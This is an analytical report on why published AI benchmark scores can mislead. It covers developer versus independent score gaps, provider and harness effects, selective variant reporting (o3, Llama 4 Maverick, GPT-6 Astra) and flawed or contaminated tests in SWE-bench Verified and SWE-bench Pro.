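SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) covers many more models and tests. As a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, Sam Donahue assembled 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. Each pair consists of a developer's score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly (p = 0.29). *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.13 and a slightly different number of models, which leads to the same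 conclusion.

Donahue took most of the independent scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs standard tests on models, and most of the developers' scores from LLM Stats, a site that collects them from papers and announcements. Epoch AI's database supplied a few hundred more of both kinds. These sources often use different names for the same model, so he used a language model to match them. It first grouped the variants of each company's name, then grouped the model names within each company and gave each match a confidence score from 0 to 1. For matches scoring below 0.85, the language model repeated the matching three times at increasing temperatures. Donahue's software accepted the match if all three attempts agreed, and otherwise rejected it or flagged it for manual review. He matched benchmark names the same way, which required separating, for example, the 2024 and 2025 editions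 of the AIME mathematics competition.

Each pair was then checked to see whether both scores were for the same model variant, benchmark version and test set-up. Pairs earned a Gold rating if all three matched, Silver if one was uncertain and Bronze if the set-ups clearly differed. Donahue discarded pairs with different models or benchmarks and flagged extreme gaps separately. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the 194 verified pairs passed the checks on model, benchmark and method.

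The check on the set-up is the weakest. Where the sources did not record the settings, a language model judged whether they matched, but it could not check prompts that were never published. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, did all the verification, so its three attempts at a match are not independent and may repeat the same misreading. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method. The serious ones include a bias towards "reasoning" variants of models, rough conversion of scores to a common scale and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. The bias towards reasoning variants could affect the headline result, because pairing a developer's score for a reasoning variant with an independent score for the plain one would produce a gap even if the developer had not exaggerated.

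The methodology page also contradicts the headline. Its example of a matched pair is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond in the developer's report and 83.5% in Artificial Analysis's run. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the mean over-reporting in the data, which cannot be right if the mean is 5.0 points.

This may be a mistake in the caption, but 0.2 could also be typical of most pairs without being the mean. If Donahue treated the pairs as independent when he calculated the interval, its width implies the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. He also reports that their distribution is skewed towards large positive values. If four fifths of the pairs had a gap of 0.2 points and one fifth had a gap of 24, the mean would be about 5 and the standard deviation nearly 10. The headline figure would then come from a minority of pairs in which something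 had gone badly wrong, such as a mismatched variant or a failed run. The median gap, or the mean for Gold pairs alone, would help settle this.

The interval around 5.0 is probably also too narrow. Artificial Analysis supplied most of the independent scores, so a fault in its harness could affect many pairs at once. Under the formula for the effective number of reports, a correlation of 0.05 between the errors would make the 194 pairs equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The 95% interval would then run from about 0 to 10 points.

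Donahue uses the same data to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, and gets a gap of 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the index. He explains the lowest figure by saying that its index leaves out developers' scores entirely. This is doubtful, because if developers in both countries inflate their scores equally, as his audit suggests, leaving those scores out should barely change the gap. The highest figure also comes from an organization that runs its own tests, Artificial Analysis.

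### How an independent score can be too low

The gap between a reported score and an independent one has two parts:

reported − independent = (reported − true) + (true − independent).

The true score is what the model would get under the stated settings if everything worked. The developer's score minus the true score is the developer's exaggeration, and the true score minus the independent score is what the evaluator failed to get out of the model. SPAR calls the whole gap between the developer's and independent scores over-reporting, but some or all of it could be the evaluators' shortfall.

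Epoch AI has shown how such losses happen. Evaluators often test models that anyone can download by renting access from a hosting company, known as a provider. Epoch ran five such models on GPQA Diamond through various providers, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for all five.

Some providers refused requests when too many arrived at once, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. Several allowed fewer tokens per answer than they advertised, which matters because a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch had to drop some providers with lower limits. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to providers, so the model scored the same there whether Epoch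 asked for low, medium or high effort.

In this experiment, Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. If 6% of its answers go missing, a model that would score 85% drops to 80%, a drop as large as SPAR's average gap. Epoch normally removes such errors before it publishes a score, but an ignored reasoning setting produces no error message, so the evaluator sees only a plausible score that is too low.

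By comparison, the wording of the question mattered little. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Differences can be much larger on agentic tests, in which the model takes many steps with software tools. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one such test, tau-bench, between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. On coding tests, changing only the harness can move a score by more than ten points.

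Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement between the two audits. Epoch compared eight leading models on a simple multiple-choice test and had removed most technical errors from its own runs. Donahue covered 15 benchmarks, so test settings were more likely to differ, and he relied on automatic matching to pair the scores. Both results could be right. Developers may exaggerate their GPQA Diamond scores by about a point, while the larger gaps on other benchmarks may have a mix of causes.

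Provider faults can also distort a trend, because they are worse for new models. Epoch found that providers served GLM-4.6, a recent model at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and that such bugs usually disappear over time. But evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out. Suppose the best models' true scores in three successive years are 60%, 70% and 80%. If a faulty provider lowers the newest model's score by 5 points, average measured growth falls from 10 points a year to 7.5.

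Mixing developers' scores with independent ones can reverse a trend. Anthropic reported 59.4% for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no worked examples, and 65% for the October version, a gain of 5.6 points. Epoch AI also used no worked examples and measured 55% for the October version. A series that took the June score from Anthropic and the October score from Epoch AI would therefore show a drop of 4.4 points. Epoch AI used the model's default temperature and no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), and Anthropic may have found settings that suited its model better.

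### Where rivals' scores come from

Developers usually publish their scores next to those of competing models, and an error in a competitor's score can mislead as much as an error in their own. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined where the competitors' scores came from in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. He chose the reports at random, in proportion to the number from each year, from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used software library.

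In 22 of the 40 reports, the developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. In seven they had copied none, and the other 11 were unclear. Only eight developers reran every competing model under one set-up. Eight reports included some third-party evaluation, broadly defined. The Mistral 7B report counts because it mentions an independent evaluation by human judges, which would not confirm any of its benchmark scores.

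Developers sometimes have to copy a competitor's scores because they cannot run its unreleased model. But copied scores were produced under the original test's settings, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the tests. And if 22 of 40 reports copy scores, many of the scores in a large collection will be repeats.

A developer can avoid unequal settings by rerunning its competitors' models itself. These runs count as independent under this report's definition, but the developer would like the competitors to do badly and has little reason to look for the prompts that work best for their models. If it tests every model with the prompt that suits its own, the comparison may still favour its own model even though the settings are equal.

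Türkoğlu's counts are provisional. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the reports and gave a quotation for every answer, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quotations existed, but no human has checked whether they support the answers. The first two models agreed about copying in 82% of reports, about rerunning in 85% and about third-party evaluation in 93%, though they may share some mistakes. The sample excludes models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, and closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

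### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have begun to run their own evaluations. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

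The six-month disagreement is not about individual scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA Diamond, and its own results for the two models are close on most of the well-known public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind on tests that DeepSeek's report did not include:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
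| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (coding; not in DeepSeek's report) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; not in DeepSeek's report) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking; not in DeepSeek's report) | 32% | 46% |

Audits that compare scores on the same benchmark, like Epoch's or Donahue's, cannot detect whether a developer chose benchmarks that favour its model. They also cannot detect whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, because that would raise the score in the independent run too. PortBench guards against such training because CAISI wrote it and has not published it. The ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used are not public either, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

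CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But the eight-month lag depends on how CAISI combined and weighted the results. Its statistical model assigns each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight when fitting this model. Hacking and abstract reasoning each had one test while mathematics had three, so the three tests in the table that DeepSeek left out carried roughly half the weight.

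CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a similar result for another Chinese model. Z.ai placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, both scored about 91%.

In both evaluations, CAISI avoided the problems with providers by running the open models on servers it controlled, and it used the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so an evaluator unaware of it could have reported a gap as large as SPAR's and blamed Z.ai.

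To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's own scores on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics test. Epoch AI describes the same practice, in which evaluators try different providers until they can match a known score. This catches real faults, but it also makes the independent score partly dependent on the developer's. An evaluator who gets a score 5 points below the developer's will look for a bug, but one who gets the same score probably won't. Agreement on a test used to check the set-up is therefore weak evidence that the developer's score was right. CAISI's later tests, which had no target score to match, are more informative.

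CAISI is independent of DeepSeek and Z.ai, but it has a stake in the results. NIST's 2025 announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation quoted the US Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI also found differences from developers' own scores, particularly in software engineering. CAISI has since acknowledged that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its harness and token limits, so a gap on that test does not show that a developer exaggerated.

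The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant. This disagreement does not by itself show bias at CAISI, because the two use different tests and weights. But a claim about whether the gap is widening needs support from more than one evaluator.

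Government results can also differ from one another. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, with a standard error of 0.9. About two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It gave GLM-5.2 24.4% on the same benchmark and Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's lead is 7.8 points within the joint evaluation, but 10.8 if an analyst takes GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report.

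## Scores for a model or set-up other than the one released

Audits like Donahue's match scores by model name, but one name can cover both a preview and a finished product, or the same model run with very different amounts of computing power. In the disputes over OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the conflicting scores may all have been accurate, because they were for different models or set-ups.

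### o3 on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024, four months before customers could use it. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said every model on the market scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said o3 got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, and a developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or try each problem many times.

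OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published its own result on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model scored about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more test-time compute, or different problems. The problems may have differed because the November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 and Epoch's later private set had 290.

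The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all 180 older problems, and all 29 correct answers were on those, the score on the older problems alone would have been 29/180, or 16%. Compute, the harness and differences between the models would still have to explain the other nine points.

OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 in December, which Business Ghana notes matched Epoch's result. A forecaster who used the lower score would have had a roughly correct figure for the released model four months early.

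Epoch's figure depends on a compute budget too. In November 2025 Epoch raised its limit on tokens per problem tenfold, to the current one million, because models were increasingly hitting the old limit. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models. A trend line that joins old scores under the smaller budget to new scores under the larger one will overstate progress, because some of the gain comes from the extra tokens.

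Better evidence that the December and April models were different comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzle tests for AI, which tested both. In each of its ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the model must work out the rule linking a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on 100 unpublished tasks, with settings that OpenAI chose. The December model, now known as o3-preview, scored 76% with 6 samples per task. It scored 88% with 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times the compute. ARC Prize later put the costs of the two runs at $2,680 and $456,000.

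The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize, an independent organisation, also produced the two higher scores for the version it tested in December, so the drop cannot come from a developer exaggerating its own results. ARC Prize stated that every released compute tier of o3 was smaller than the December version.

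The two versions differed in more than compute. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products and able to read images. The company had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but had not trained the released version on them directly. Because so much changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the drop came from compute.

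Plotting each result by date would show OpenAI's best score falling from 88% to 53% in four months, although the company had lost no ability. Forecasters can reasonably track either what developers have achieved in the laboratory or what customers can use, but a preview score belongs only in a laboratory series.

Even a single run can give two very different scores. At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. If missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first were the easier ones.

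### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had paid for the test on which it reported the 25%. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

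Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. It became a controversy in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong (Fortune, 2025). Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the lack of openness was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on the holdout set, which it was still developing.

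Some commenters replied that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems or answers. If its researchers ran many experimental models on FrontierMath and kept the changes that raised the score, the benchmark would still influence development. A promise not to train on the problems does not rule this out. Other developers could not do the same, so comparisons between their models and OpenAI's may favor OpenAI.

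Epoch's 10% is mild evidence that the model it tested had not memorised the answers, since a model that had should have scored much higher. But we can infer little from it about the December model, which may have been trained differently. Epoch's run was independent of OpenAI in that Epoch chose the settings and did the testing, though OpenAI had paid for the problems and held most of the solutions.

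Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the 2026 edition with corrections to 42% of the problems, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment, kept control of publication and reported a score of 2% on the hardest tier.

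### Llama 4 Maverick and the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model that leads another by D points is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the votes between them, which is about 64% for a lead of 100 points.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta got that rating with an "experimental chat version" that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the Arena's operators added it.

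Reports of Meta's response differ. Business Ghana writes that Meta admitted promoting scores for a version other than the one it released. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, writes that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores in this way, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Meta's announcement did call the ranked version experimental, so part of the dispute is whether that label was clear enough.

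Meta chose which model the public voted on, so the voters' independence did not ensure that the 1417 score applied to the released model. A database would probably still list the score as an independent result, because members of the public cast the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that the Arena gave a few large developers a more general advantage. These companies could privately test several unreleased variants and choose which one to make public. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4.

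Testing many variants and publishing the highest score raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose there are ten such variants, and each one's rating includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If each rating has probability p of being below a given value, the highest is below it with probability p¹⁰, since all ten must be. This equals one half when p = 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933, which for a normal variable corresponds to a value 1.5σ above the mean. So the median of the highest rating is 1.5σ above the variants' true level. Its mean is slightly higher, at 1.54σ.

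| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |

If σ is 10 rating points, a developer would gain about 15 points without improving its model by testing ten equally good variants and publishing only the highest score. If developers typically tested two variants in one year and 27 a few years later, this inflation would grow by about 14 points and make the trend line too steep.

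The Arena's operators rejected the criticism. They said they tried to honour every developer's requests for tests, and that developers could not just report their highest private score because the Arena published scores only for publicly released models. They also objected that the paper's simulation treated the differences between variants as luck, when the best variant may win because it is better.

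This last objection is partly right. If the variants' true ratings have standard deviation t and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best-scoring of ten variants is expected to score 1.54√(t² + σ²) above the average. A share t²/(t² + σ²) of that lead is real. If t and σ are both 10 points, the lead is about 22 points, and half of it is luck. The developer has found a better variant, but its published rating is about 11 points too high. The operators could remove this excess by discarding the private votes and rating the chosen variant on new ones.

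Selection works the same way on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved by some model in at least one run. No model reached 57% in a single run, but the figure shows how much choosing among many runs can raise a score.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

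ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the aim and the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games (which ARC Prize does not publish, but must send to developers' servers for testing) under two harnesses:

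| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they carry forward from one request to the next. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations into summaries, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

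OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI says its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again at each move. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products.

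ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because their designers can build knowledge of the games into them. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which manages memory in a general way and contains no strategy for the games.

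Comparing scores from different harnesses overstated Astra's gain over Sol. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, repeated the comparison without this caveat. The gain from Sol to Astra is 92.1 points in the mixed comparison, but 54.9 points when both models use the standard harness.

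For a trend series that began on the standard harness, the right figure is 62.7%. Using 99.9% for the newest point would add the effect of the harness to the effect of the model. Other models can also gain from a better harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

The 99.9% score is a valid measure of what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI provides. A company deciding whether to use Astra would care more about this score, since it can turn those features on. The score could also start a second series, but that would require earlier models' scores on the same harness. Sol's 38.3% is not quite suitable for this because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones.

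The standard harness lowered Sol's score on the public games by 25 points and Astra's score on the semi-private games, at max effort, by about 36. If developers increasingly train models to rely on preserved reasoning, a harness that discards it will understate the growth in what their products can do. The standard series would still be consistent, but it would be a poor basis for predicting the performance of complete products.

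Astra's standard scores are also too noisy to justify their decimal places, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, which is odd enough that a repeat run would be useful.

OpenAI's announcement and ARC Prize's both give a score of 99.9%, probably from the same measurement. Forlini reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's score at max effort. The published 99.9% is ARC Prize's score at high effort, and OpenAI says its table shows the best result at any effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced one of ARC Prize's results with a higher one. Here the choice added only 1.3 points, because all the adapter scores were close to the maximum.

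OpenAI changed other figures in the same announcement after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it did not sell. A later version of the post gives the original figures for both models. People who copied these scores on different days could therefore have recorded different rates of progress.

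### What an independent tester has to fix in advance

An independent tester can avoid most of these problems by choosing the model version, harness and compute budget, and deciding whether to publish, before seeing any results.

The tester should record the exact model version and reasoning level, and whether customers can get them. If the developer offers a preview, the tester can still run it, but should list its score separately and test the released model later, as ARC Prize did with o3.

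If a tester has to replace the harness, running several older models on both versions shows how much of the next jump in scores comes from the new harness. ARC Prize now reports results from its two harnesses separately, which is a good start, but the new series can't show a trend until it includes older models.

The compute budget is the hardest condition to keep constant. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000 under its testing policy, and in 2024 it left the expensive o3-preview result off its public leaderboard for exceeding that amount. Yet every Astra run in its table exceeded the limit, costing from $17,332 to $49,791. Relaxing the limit for the newest models raises the most recent part of the trend line. The tester also needs a rule for scoring answers the model never returns, since o3's high-effort score ranged from 30% to 82% depending on that rule alone.

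Finally, the tester must commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. If a developer can block any score below its model's true level and the noise is normally distributed, the remaining scores will be too high by 0.8 standard deviations of the noise on average, even if every test was honest and the tester never chose among runs. ARC Prize's policy gives sponsors no veto and requires publication within 30 days of a model's release, or of the end of testing if the model is already public. ARC Prize must also explain why it left out any reasoning level.

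## SWE-bench Verified: separate runs of the same faulty test

A tester who sets the model version, harness and compute budget in advance will still get a wrong result if the test has errors. AI developers, Epoch AI and commercial evaluators all used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to track how well models write software. In 2026 OpenAI reported that the tests for many of the benchmark's hardest problems reject correct answers.

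### From a bug report to a score

The problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and report bugs. In each case, somebody reported a fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, a programmer wrote a fix, and the project accepted it along with new or changed tests.

The benchmark gives a model the bug report and the code as it was before a human fixed the bug. The model edits the code and submits its changes, known as a patch. The marking software then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch fixes the bug. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch must pass every test in both sets to count.

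The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix may work just as well and still fail them.

The original SWE-bench of 2023 had many problems of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. OpenAI published the 500 best in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

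### What the harness adds or takes away

On SWE-bench Verified, the harness determines how the model can search and edit the code and how long it can work. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives both figures as percentage points.) Brand and Denain list a larger gap for DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch's tools at the time and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, which used another harness.

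A model can score lower with its developer's own harness than with another. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists GPT-5.5 at 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page. The model scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which it can only type commands.

Evaluators also leave out different problems. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because it had trouble setting up the rest. If a model solves 75% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved. Epoch AI uses 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, and expects the exclusions to make very little difference because at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16 excluded problems.

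On 12 February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, then reran the most important models. Epoch wrote in its changelog that their scores improved "significantly", but gave no before-and-after figures there. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog summary, reports that GPT-5.1 got 68% on the new harness, still about eight points below OpenAI's 76.3%, and GPT-5.2 got 74%. Epoch's main graph now shows only results from the new version, so the upgrade does not affect the trend.

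### OpenAI's audit of the hardest problems

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

They judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be flawed. In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named get_annotation. The bug report does not mention that name, so a working patch fails if it uses any other. In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things the report did not mention. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics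 library at once. The model is given the report for one of them, but the tests cover all three. The last seven problems had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which o3 had failed. A faulty test makes a problem hard to pass, so faulty problems should be more common among these than in the whole benchmark. The audit would also have missed most tests with the opposite fault, which accept bad patches, because o3 would usually have passed those.

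Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 25 to 50 of the 500 problems (5% to 10%) were invalid. They examined 40 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and rejected 14, even though they counted doubtful cases as errors. OpenAI's count of 82 is well above their range, which suggests that reviewers' standards differ a lot. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

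OpenAI also found contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. This is hard to avoid because all 12 projects are public. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's description, human fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three questioned models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID.

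GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which is not specified in the bug report. The model's written reasoning included a remark that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. A patch that matches such an arbitrary detail is suspicious for the same reason as a mistake shared by two sources.

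This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to their scores.

By September 2026 Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 on all 500 problems, which leaves 15 failures. Even if all 15 were among the 82 problems that OpenAI judged flawed, Opus 5 passed the other 67. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what the tests required. OpenAI may also have been too harsh in calling these problems extremely difficult or impossible. The test environment may also have leaked the fixes. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder beat much larger models because its environment apparently contained the project's later history, including the fixes. Epoch deletes that history and blocks network access.

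Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

### The replacement had faults too

In February OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks whose fixes average 107 lines across four files. Scale chose projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, and had people clarify the task descriptions and check the tests. Other evaluators also adopted it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would use it and run every model in the same harness.

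In July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task separately, and their review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

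The two counts are not fully independent, because both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. Neither review could find a broken task that the filter had missed.

Several outsiders have audited the benchmark by other methods. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended Pro, used Claude to examine 100 random tasks. It found that the most common fault was lenient tests, which barely checked the feature the task asked for. A reader commented that an audit of the full set had found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate was higher, but it also counted lenient tests as broken. Excluding tasks whose main fault was lenient tests lowers OpenAI's two counts to about 23% and 25%, close to the upper figure in the comment.

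Morph, which sells coding tools, reports an audit by Datacurve in which SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Scale has not confirmed those figures, and Datacurve makes a competing benchmark. Morph also reports that Scale released a second version of SWE-bench Pro in September with 642 validated tasks. Scale says its reference solutions pass all 642. That rules out tests nobody can pass, but a test that accepts the reference solution can still reject every other correct one.

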